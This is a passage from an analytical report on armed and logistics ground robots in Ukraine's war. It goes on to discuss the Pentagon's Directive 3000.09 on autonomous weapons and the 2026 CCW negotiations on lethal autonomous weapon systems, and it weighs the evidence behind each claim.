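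The brigade is unusual in how much it uses robots for evacuation. It reports that robots now carry all its wounded and dead from the battlefield, whereas soldiers quoted in UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* say robots carry out up to 0.3 per cent of all medical evacuations. Both figures could be right if the second covers every unit and every stage of the journey to hospital.

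Another widely repeated claim is that robots have cut casualties by up to 30 per cent. The figure probably comes from a 2024 model by Ukraine's General Staff, not from recorded casualties. Bidochko describes the model as an estimate of what systematic use could achieve in the units that robots support.

### Assaults by machines alone

In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Hlyboke, in the Kharkiv region, with more than 50 unmanned machines. *Ukraine’s Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment* (Boyer, 2025), an analysis for the US Army, describes how the machines worked together. Large flying drones laid mines, watched the battlefield and relayed radio signals. Some ground robots carried machine guns, and others were packed with anti-tank mines to blow up in Russian positions. Small attack drones helped the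 ground robots find their targets.

The brigade had started planning in July. It rehearsed the attack so that operators could coordinate their machines, and it chose routes based on the terrain and likely jamming. The assault drove the Russians out, but Ukrainian soldiers then had to move in and hold the position.

Mud stopped two machines, and Russian fire destroyed none. Boyer takes this as a sign that the attack had suppressed Russian defences, but it could also mean that there were few defenders. He relies on press reports and Ukrainian accounts, so his analysis does not independently confirm the brigade's version.

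Others have since claimed the same first. The 3rd Assault Brigade called a July 2025 operation the first successful assault by unmanned platforms alone. In April 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that such platforms had captured an enemy position "for the first time in the history of this war". Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) saw his statement as mainly a public relations move. 404 Media could not tell which mission he meant. He may have meant the brigade's 2025 operation, which also ended in a surrender without Ukrainian losses. The Debrief noted that nobody had fully verified his claim independently.

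### Forty-five days at an intersection

The same brigade says that one of its robots, a Droid TW 12.7 machine-gun carrier from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, defended a key intersection for 45 days in 2025. Its operator was about 10 kilometres away, and flying drones watched for Russian soldiers. A military spokesperson says in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) that once someone had confirmed a threat, the operator received a signal and fired the gun.

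The robot stood alone at the position for six weeks, but it depended on people for servicing. It needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all, according to Kirichenko (2026) in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. It is unclear whether soldiers went to the robot or brought it back, and what guarded the intersection if it left.

The unit claims that the gun stopped every attempt to break through and that no Ukrainians died. The military news outlet ArmyInform repeated this in *Our terminator* (2025), when the 3rd Army Corps released a video. But footage of a robot firing cannot show that it held a position for 45 days, and the accounts give neither the number of attacks nor their strength. Washington Technology dates the operation to the summer, but Kirichenko dates it to late 2025.

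An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026) states that the AI system "directly engaged enemy forces". The soldiers who operated the robot, who were in a better position to know, say they controlled it from a shelter.

### Losses, breakdowns and crews

There is no public failure rate for Ukraine's ground robots as a whole. The monthly totals count only successful missions, because they come from a system that logs successes and awards units points for them. Units spend these points on equipment.

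The partial figures vary widely. According to the Lowy Institute, one Ukrainian officer said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. Eugene, a company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade, described to CEPA, an American think tank, a bad evacuation he had helped to navigate, on an exposed road with a poor satellite link. He guessed that 95 out of 100 missions like it would fail. On easier routes, one robot made 18 supply runs in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move.

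The chief executive of Tencore, a robot maker, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. At that rate, the 15,000 robots delivered in 2025 would have replaced a year's losses for only 8 to 20 brigades. Most brigades presumably lost fewer, since many had hardly begun to use robots.

Whether such losses are acceptable depends on the task. Ukraine lost six robots trying to rescue a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days, before the seventh brought him back alive. A ground robot can cost $10,000 to $30,000, so the rescue was worth the losses. Such losses are harder to justify for resupplying an armed robot that needs ammunition every two days. If only one supply robot in five gets through, the unit must expect to send five for each reload, or risk soldiers instead.

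Russian drones destroy most of the robots that Ukraine loses, according to the Modern War Institute, and mines immobilise others. Many also fail without enemy action. A commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *"Future of war" meets Ukraine's black soil* says that robots that did well in tests often break down on their first mission because of overheating electronics or weak components. Wet soil clogs the wheels and tracks. A battery that should last 20 kilometres drains much faster in mud and snow and then needs about four hours to charge, according to a crew in Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats*.

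Robots also need a lot of people to operate and maintain them. On the supply run that CEPA describes, one soldier drove the robot, a second navigated and a third took it close to the front by van. Ukrainian brigades have workshops of 10 to 12 people to repair and modify their unmanned systems. "So far we have not reduced personnel, we have reduced risk," Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka said in July 2025, as translated from Verkkouutiset's *Näin taistelurobotit moukaroivat hyökkääjää*.

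Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps nonetheless wants unmanned systems to replace about a third of its front-line troops by the end of 2026, according to Mint's *Unmanned frontline*. It could meet that target by moving soldiers from trenches to control rooms. To reduce personnel overall, each operator would have to handle several robots, which risks overloading the operator, as with a bank of sentry guns.

### What the software does

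Software helps Ukrainian operators find targets. DevDroid has added a system that uses several cameras, including thermal ones, to detect and identify soldiers at longer range. The system can recognise them from up to 2 kilometres away, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*.

Companies sell some of these functions as small modules, each a chip with software and sometimes a camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the modules can recognise targets and steer the last part of an approach, and that they fit both flying drones and the gun turrets of ground robots. A turret that recognises a target could also keep its gun aimed at the target as it moves. There is less public evidence of ground robots doing this in combat than of software detecting targets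 for an operator.

Craters, mud and rubble make autonomous navigation harder on the ground than in the air. Bidochko writes that most robots described as autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles. A Khartiia drone regiment made the most ambitious claim, telling reporters in autumn 2026 that a robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a mission without an operator's intervention. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser beforehand to build a three-dimensional model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to navigate and avoid obstacles. Navigation would be much harder on an unscanned route, or on a scanned one after a night of shelling had changed the terrain.

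Humans make all attack decisions, according to a CSIS finding cited by The Decoder. Bidochko reported in September 2026 that operators kept the important ones. The gun that Ukraine landed by unmanned boat on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit in July 2026 was remotely operated, with AI-assisted targeting. The chief executive of Ark Robotics, another manufacturer, estimates that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, but it is unclear what he counts as a system or as truly autonomous.

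Olena Kryzhanivska, a defence analyst who first reported the 45-day operation, told Washington Technology that Ukrainians oppose letting ground robots decide to kill because civilians, including children and elderly people, still live where the army fights. This is a good reason for restraint, but it is weaker where civilians have left, and the army is under pressure to make its robots more autonomous.

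### How lost links favour autonomy

Ground robots lose their connection more easily than aerial drones because hills, trees and buildings block radio signals. Russian jamming makes this worse, and Ukraine's own jammers can too. Many early robots had a control range of 2 to 5 kilometres, but supply and evacuation routes now stretch 15 to 20 kilometres through ground that Russian drones patrol.

Crews often use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over longer distances. Even without jamming, it may carry too little data for clear video from a combat robot. During the evacuation Eugene described, the connection dropped every 5 metres, and the robot took two and a half hours to carry a wounded soldier 1.7 kilometres. Since mid-2026, Russia has deployed equipment designed to jam Starlink's frequencies.

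Russian crews lost access to Starlink and had to steer their ground robots with handheld consoles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*. The report relies on the Ukrainian military's account of its enemy, so it deserves some caution. If the account is right, Russian soldiers must go close to the front to operate the robots, which reduces the protection the robots are meant to provide.

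A robot that loses its link either stops or goes out of control, a communications specialist known as Flash says in Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine's 25,000 combat robots isn't hardware*. For supply robots, software that drives the robot home or on to its destination largely solves this problem. The same software would save an armed robot, but the robot's gun would be useless until the link returned. Russian troops have good reason to jam links at a defended intersection just before they attack it, so a commander who relies on the gun will want it to work without an operator.

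Automatic navigation raises the share of small flying attack drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, according to The Decoder. An operator typically chooses the target, so the drones are not fully autonomous. But if the link fails, the software finishes the approach and the operator can no longer call off the attack.

Better communications can relieve some of this pressure. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) notes that nobody can jam a fibre-optic cable, although the cable limits the robot's range and an explosion can cut it. Eugene's company uses a robot that switches automatically between 16 connection points, and a small aircraft carrying a transmitter can extend its range from about 7 kilometres to 30. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute's near-term priorities are automatic switching of this kind, navigation without satellite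 positioning, and routine tasks such as loading, none of which requires a robot to fire by itself.

### Surrendering to a robot

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, protects fighters who surrender or are out of action through wounds. Those who surrender must clearly show that they intend to. Anyone protected loses that protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers people whom the attacker should have recognised, in the circumstances, as out of the fight, so an attacker who fails to notice a surrender can still break the rule. Soldiers who are only retreating remain lawful targets.

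The ICRC doubts that machines can apply this rule reliably, because it depends on context and a person's intentions. The July 2025 operation shows how much a human operator may have to understand.

In the Kharkiv region, the 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian dugout in a position that had withstood two earlier assaults. According to the brigade's account in Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, a flying drone struck first. A ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines, which held more than 20 kilograms of explosive, then drove to the entrance and exploded. Part of the dugout survived, so the crew received an order to hit it again. As another robot approached, the two surviving Russians held out a handwritten cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender.

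The operators called off the strike and sent down a small camera drone. The Russians followed it and lay on the ground, and Ukrainian soldiers took them prisoner. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* also reports two prisoners. The brigade's video of the explosion and the sign is better evidence than a bare claim, but the brigade chose what to publish. CNN, in a report carried by KRDO, described the unit's claim to a historic first as hard to corroborate.

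The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) gives a different account involving the same brigade, region and month. It reports that a ground robot fired a rocket and broadcast a message telling the Russians to surrender or die, and that 17 of them came out. This could be a separate operation or a garbled version of the first.

A machine deciding alone would have had to recognize the cardboard as a surrender, apply one message to two men and cancel an attack already under way. A detector that looked only for raised hands could have missed the surrender. Automatic approach makes attack drones much more effective, but if the second robot had lost its link and finished its approach that way, nobody could have stopped it, and it could have killed two men who had surrendered.

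In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered near Lyman to a Droid TW-7.62, another armed robot from DevDroid. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* (2026) calls the robot autonomous, but Litnarovych of the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media describes it as remotely operated. The manufacturer's video shows the men approaching one at a time, taking off their equipment and lying down. Futurism's *Sir Render* says they came out of a building with their arms raised and one appeared to be covered in blood.

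A surrendering man has to lower his hands to take off his equipment, and from a distance this may look like reaching for a weapon. Software that judged each moment separately would be dangerous. If it checked him once a second, was right 99 per cent of the time and made its mistakes independently, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of classing him as a fighter at least once in two minutes (1 − 0.99¹²⁰). To avoid this, the software would have to keep a record that he had surrendered, track him behind walls and smoke, and change its assessment only if he did something hostile or tried to escape. It would also have to tell him apart from a comrade who was still shooting.

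A wounded soldier who can no longer fight may give no signal. Blood is not proof, since a bleeding soldier may still be able to fight, and one who lies still may be unconscious or aiming a rifle. An operator can watch for longer, look from another angle with a flying drone or call out through a loudspeaker, but these checks depend on good video.

Robots cannot take prisoners into custody by themselves. UNITED24 Media describes several documented cases in which drone operators kept surrendering soldiers in view and guided them until Ukrainian troops could take over. *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (Euromaidan Press, 2026), which relies on an officer in the unit, reports that some Russians near Huliaipole surrendered after hearing a machine gun, unaware that it belonged to a robot. Ukrainian soldiers behind the robot took them prisoner. Armed robots also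 cannot search for the wounded or care for them, so people must do this.

As in a police siege, a remote operator can be patient, because a false surrender usually puts only the robot at risk. Designers could also program an autonomous weapon to hold fire whenever it detected a possible surrender. But enemy soldiers would soon learn which gestures stopped the gun, and some would use them to get past it, even though the law of war forbids false surrender. The army would then have to either accept that people could fool the gun or make it quicker to shoot, which would increase the risk to those who really were surrendering.

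## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

An American military unit would have to satisfy Directive 3000.09, an internal policy of the US Department of Defense, before using a ground robot that picks out people and shoots them by itself. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It sets conditions for design, testing and use but does not ban any type of weapon. Certain weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding.

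The latest known version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the whole department and both lethal and non-lethal force. It excludes unarmed machines, mines, cyber weapons, and munitions that are unguided or manually guided. A Knightscope K5 patrolling a military base would therefore be outside the directive unless it were armed.

### What counts as autonomous

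Under the 2023 directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Weapons with a human on the loop, which the directive calls operator-supervised, also count. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, so a gun wired to a simple motion sensor would count. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, used "human operator" instead of "operator". The change makes little difference because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

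A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and rank possible targets, alert the operator and even decide when to fire. A robot that waits for a clear shot at a soldier the operator has selected is still semi-autonomous.

A specific group means something like one particular formation of enemy tanks, not all tanks of one model. By the same reasoning, a robot programmed to shoot anyone who crosses a line is autonomous, even though a person drew the line.

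### Judgment, tests and legal review

The directive requires a weapon's design to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and the phrase does not require a human in the loop. A commander who decides where and when to switch on an autonomous weapon might be exercising enough judgment, depending on the weapon. A Pentagon official said in June 2026 that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. If that is accurate, current practice is stricter than the directive.

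The testing rules also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must use realistic conditions and opponents who adapt to the weapon. They look for unexpected behaviour, try to hack the system and confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. After a software change, testers check that the safety features still work.

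The directive gives no maximum error rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence", and designers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon effective.

Lawyers must also check each weapon against domestic and international law, especially the law of war. A weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and a completed one before fielding.

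### Senior approval and its exemptions

Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second-highest military officer. Before fielding, the weapon needs approval again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Formal development begins only after a preliminary design review, so engineers can build prototypes without senior approval.

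An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not mention the separate rules on testing and legal review, so those presumably still apply.

Four kinds of weapon need no senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
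- supervised autonomous weapons that defend a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only materiel, meaning equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel
- autonomous weapons that use force that is both non-lethal and non-kinetic, and only against materiel, such as a radio jammer that disables drones

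The second exemption suits ships' guns like the Phalanx. None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers force against people, so a robot that chose human targets by itself and gave them electric shocks would need the same approval as one that shot them.

South Korea's Super aEgis II has an unsupervised mode that its maker says no customer uses. An American version would still need senior approval unless the maker removed its autonomous modes.

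### A robot guard at an air base

The following case and its figures are invented. The US Air Force wants a wheeled robot with a machine gun to patrol inside the fence of a base abroad. The robot drives itself, detects people with a thermal camera and sends video to a control room.

In the simplest case, the robot points out an intruder, and an operator examines the video, selects the intruder as the target and fires. The directive treats this robot as a semi-autonomous weapon. It needs no senior review, but someone must document why it is exempt before development and again before fielding.

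The Air Force still has to test the robot and have lawyers review it. The tests should show that operators can tell an attacker from a lost mechanic at night and in rain, that the gun stays on the selected person if someone else walks past, and that a hacker cannot fire it. If the robot lost its link and picked a new target by itself, it would no longer be semi-autonomous.

*A person can veto.* Suppose the robot selects an intruder, alerts a supervisor and fires after ten seconds unless the supervisor stops it. The base is a staffed installation and the attack may be sudden, but the second exemption does not apply because the target is a person. The robot therefore needs senior approval before development and again before fielding.

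If the same robot fired only at attacking drones, it could qualify for the exemption. A truck racing towards the gate is harder to classify, because shooting at it could kill the driver. The directive refers readers to a military dictionary for the meaning of "materiel" and does not mention occupied vehicles.

The tests must show that the supervisor can intervene before the robot does unacceptable damage. Suppose the alert takes one second to arrive, the supervisor needs three seconds to notice it and five to judge the scene, and the command to stop takes another second. Together these steps use up all ten seconds. If two robots raise an alert at once, one of them will probably fire before the supervisor has looked. The tests should therefore include tired supervisors, simultaneous alerts and a failing radio link. The directive does not explicitly require a supervised weapon to hold fire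 if its link fails, but the reviewers would have good reason to demand this.

*The robot fires alone.* This version also needs approval twice, and the directive does not rule it out in principle. Because no one supervises the robot, the tests have to show that the software itself can tell attackers from airmen, contractors and people who are surrendering or wounded. They must also account for bullets that miss and fly beyond the fence.

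Showing this takes many trials. If the robot encounters 300 harmless people in realistic tests and shoots none of them, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it would shoot fewer than about 1 in 100 (3 ÷ 300, by a standard statistical rule). At that rate, if 20 harmless people came near the robot each day, it could still wrongly shoot one about every five days.

To show with the same confidence that the robot would wrongly shoot no more than one person a year on average, testers would need about 22,000 error-free trials. If a supervisor reliably stopped nine out of ten wrongful shots, about 2,200 would be enough, but testers would have to test the supervisor too. Simulations can provide many trials, but they cover only the situations their designers thought to include.

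The trials should include cases in which all the evidence agrees and is wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, although software might have warned him that something did not fit. His example shows that several observers can share a mistake, and a robot's sensors could do the same. Because the error was human, it does not show that a machine would have done worse.

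The legal review would depend on where the base was and whether there was a war. In peacetime, most intruders are trespassers or thieves, and the guards would generally have to meet the police standard for firearms. A robot that fires at anyone inside the fence could not meet that standard, however accurately it detected people.

### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September. No later release has been confirmed, so the exemptions and approval steps above may be out of date.

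Other Pentagon decisions suggest that the new version may favour speed. A targeting manual revised in April 2026 says that fast-moving warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", though NDTV reports that it also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of weapons against drones. Lawyers should now finish reviewing these weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The order would help an air base get an anti-drone gun but does not cover robots that shoot at intruders.

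Hegseth also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, so its commander will have little patience for a slow review.

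Some senators have objected. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgment. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep people in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If the provision became law, the Pentagon could not remove it by rewriting its own directive.

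### The dispute with Anthropic

The order to revise the directive came a few months after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon responded in February and March with actions that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls coercive and unprecedented.

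Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive, which lets senior officials approve an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses. But the Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own policy, while changing a contract requires the supplier's agreement. The order to revise the directive shows how quickly its limits could change.

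The two sides also needed to agree on what "fully autonomous" meant. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the directive's definitions became part of the dispute, but the directive does not use that term. Anthropic's condition would clearly have kept its models out of the air-base robot that fires on its own. It would have kept them out of the robot with a human veto only if a supervised weapon counts as fully autonomous.

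The condition and the senior review don't cover software that only suggests targets to people. The Washington Post reported, according to IANS, that an Anthropic chatbot helped the US military identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. That is about one every minute and a half, although many teams may have been working in parallel. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. The directive's testing rules could then apply to such software even if a person approved every strike.

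### Objections and replies

Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Its most obvious weakness is that it doesn't define "appropriate". Defenders can reply that a flexible standard suits very different weapons. A ship's gun may have seconds to stop a missile over open sea, while an air-base guard can often watch an intruder for minutes. Requiring human approval of every shot would make the ship's gun useless, but a rule loose enough for the ship would be dangerous at the base.

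This is a good reason not to apply one detailed rule to every weapon, but it does not explain why there are no detailed rules for each kind. The Pentagon could keep the general standard and add, for example, that a ground robot may fire at a person only after an operator has approved that shot.

Approval is also internal. The three officials work for the same department as the people who want the weapon, and the working group that advises them consists entirely of government employees. However, these reviewers can see classified test results, and the policy official and the military officer do not run the programmes they review. Defence laws passed in 2023 and 2024 also require the Pentagon to notify Congress of changes to the directive and report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. The public sees much less, and DefenseScoop (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming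 about how it has applied the review to particular weapons.

Recent evidence raises doubts about the Pentagon's internal oversight of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that promotes these principles had filled 3 of its 10 posts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and it is unclear whether any needed senior review, where the lack of a monitoring plan would be grounds to refuse fielding.

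Some critics thought the 2023 revision made autonomous weapons easier to deploy, and Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that it seemed designed to do so. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the new version added a flow chart and the working group but no major new limits, and described it as making a vague process usable. Both may be right, because clearer steps help a programme get approval and also make skipped steps easier to notice.

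Directive 3000.09 does not bind police or private guards. The Dallas police did not need Pentagon approval for their robot, and a security company could arm a patrol robot without the directive's review. This is a gap in American regulation more than a fault in the directive, because the Pentagon has no general authority over either group. State legislatures have that authority and could require police departments to meet similar testing standards before arming a robot. They would need a different legal test, though, because the directive's test centres on the law of war.

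## The Geneva talks on lethal autonomous weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have been discussing a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2014. A treaty would be harder to change than the Pentagon's directive, which the department can rewrite on its own. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which dates from 1980 and has 128 states parties. Its protocols restrict weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol.

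In November 2026 the parties agreed to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) within two years. They did not agree whether it will be a treaty or a set of commitments without legal force.

### From informal meetings to a draft

The parties took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) began work in 2017. By 2019 it had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that people cannot delegate responsibility to machines, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

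In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in a speech, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, published by the Government of the Netherlands. "Instrument" can mean a binding protocol or a political declaration, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft.

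By December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) had two tiers. The first prohibited the use of any LAWS that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or has effects that its users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The second called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over all other LAWS. States were to ensure this by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and by making sure someone could switch the weapon off in time.

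Support for turning the draft into an instrument grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. The number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026, the peace organisation WILPF reported. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, but in den Bosch said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

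### A definition based on capability

The group officially adopted its report on 4 September 2026, but Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both can be right, because on the evening of 4 September in den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline.

The report characterises a LAWS as a combination of one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls this wording a mixed success.

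According to an automatic UN transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record before the adoption that the group understood the definition to depend on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a sentry gun with an automatic mode, such as South Korea's Super aEgis II, is a LAWS even if its owner never uses that mode.

Under the definition, a weapon is a LAWS if the people planning or carrying out the attack choose only a category of target and the machine selects which members of it to attack. It is not a LAWS if they have chosen a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction.

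The December draft had described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components. In den Bosch said the new phrase, "operating together", had the same meaning, but Sari doubts this. Under the old wording, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. The new wording is looser, so an unarmed patrol robot could become part of a LAWS because its camera can pass targets to a gun tower. Countries that have joined Additional Protocol I must review new weapons for legality, and they might have to include the patrol robot. Sari thinks it is unclear whether the group intended this.

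The word "lethal" causes another difficulty. Under the December draft, a LAWS still met the definition if it was used only to injure people or destroy objects, and in den Bosch read the September version in a similar way. A robot with a rifle is therefore covered even if its owner orders it to aim at legs. It is less clear whether the definition covers a robot that carries only a shock device. Such devices sometimes kill, so the robot is capable of causing death, but a government could argue that the definition doesn't include weapons that kill only by rare accident.

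### What the final week removed

The characterisation, the requirement of human control and judgement, and the restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law all remained after the final negotiations. When he presented the report the following week, In den Bosch also listed measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

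On 3 September, in den Bosch himself deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters. The December draft had said that states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that no one could use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

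American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours of the last day revising the draft behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post report relayed by IANS. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, and lists four kinds of cut.

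The report no longer refers to design and development, whereas the December draft required states to take its rules into account from the design stage. The omission matters for machines like the RT-G or Fuxi because a manufacturer decides early on whether a person can see the target clearly and whether the weapon stops when the link fails, and an army that receives a finished robot can do little to change either.

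The reference to ethical considerations has also been removed. It called only for "due regard", so it would have had little legal effect, but critics could have cited it.

Human Rights Watch also says that the report requires compliance only with IHL, whereas the draft had referred to "international law, in particular IHL". In den Bosch's summary uses the broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict". That could include human rights law, parts of which still apply in war. Some delegates had made this point in the group, according to another UN transcript. Under either wording, the requirement concerns armed conflict.

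The fourth cut removed predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These words entered the text after the December draft, in a version that Human Rights Watch praised three days before the adoption in its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). In den Bosch acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed concepts in IHL. Those delegations had a point, since a word like "reliable" needs a test and a threshold before a soldier or an engineer can apply it. But the group could have defined the words instead of deleting them.

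The Post also reported the deletion of a provision that would have required people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack. Human Rights Watch does not mention this cut. If the provision meant every individual target, it would have put a human in the loop for every strike and ruled out autonomous use of force. It may have meant only categories of target, which would have been a much weaker rule.

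A smaller change concerns the word "human". Türkiye's delegate referred to the report's passages on "control and human judgment", while Human Rights Watch had asked the group to put "human" before both nouns. Without the first "human", a government might argue that a timer or an electronic boundary provides the control and that a person need only supply the judgement. The delegate added that the phrase should not require constant direct human control.

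France named other subjects that still need work, including reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, and technical standards for tests. The December draft had asked states to prevent mission parameters from changing significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during a mission.

### The November conference

The Seventh Review Conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026. *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article relaying Reuters, reports that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and that around 100 countries favoured binding rules fairly soon. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It called on states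 "to negotiate an instrument", in the ICRC's words. The 2025 resolution had asked only that the CCW's parties complete their draft with a view to future negotiation. Neither resolution could compel the conference to act.

Russia delayed the conference with procedural objections from the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian account of The Guardian's report. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia was not acting in good faith, while the Americans were looking for a text that everyone could accept. The conference also excluded from the negotiations several states that are not parties to the convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the president.

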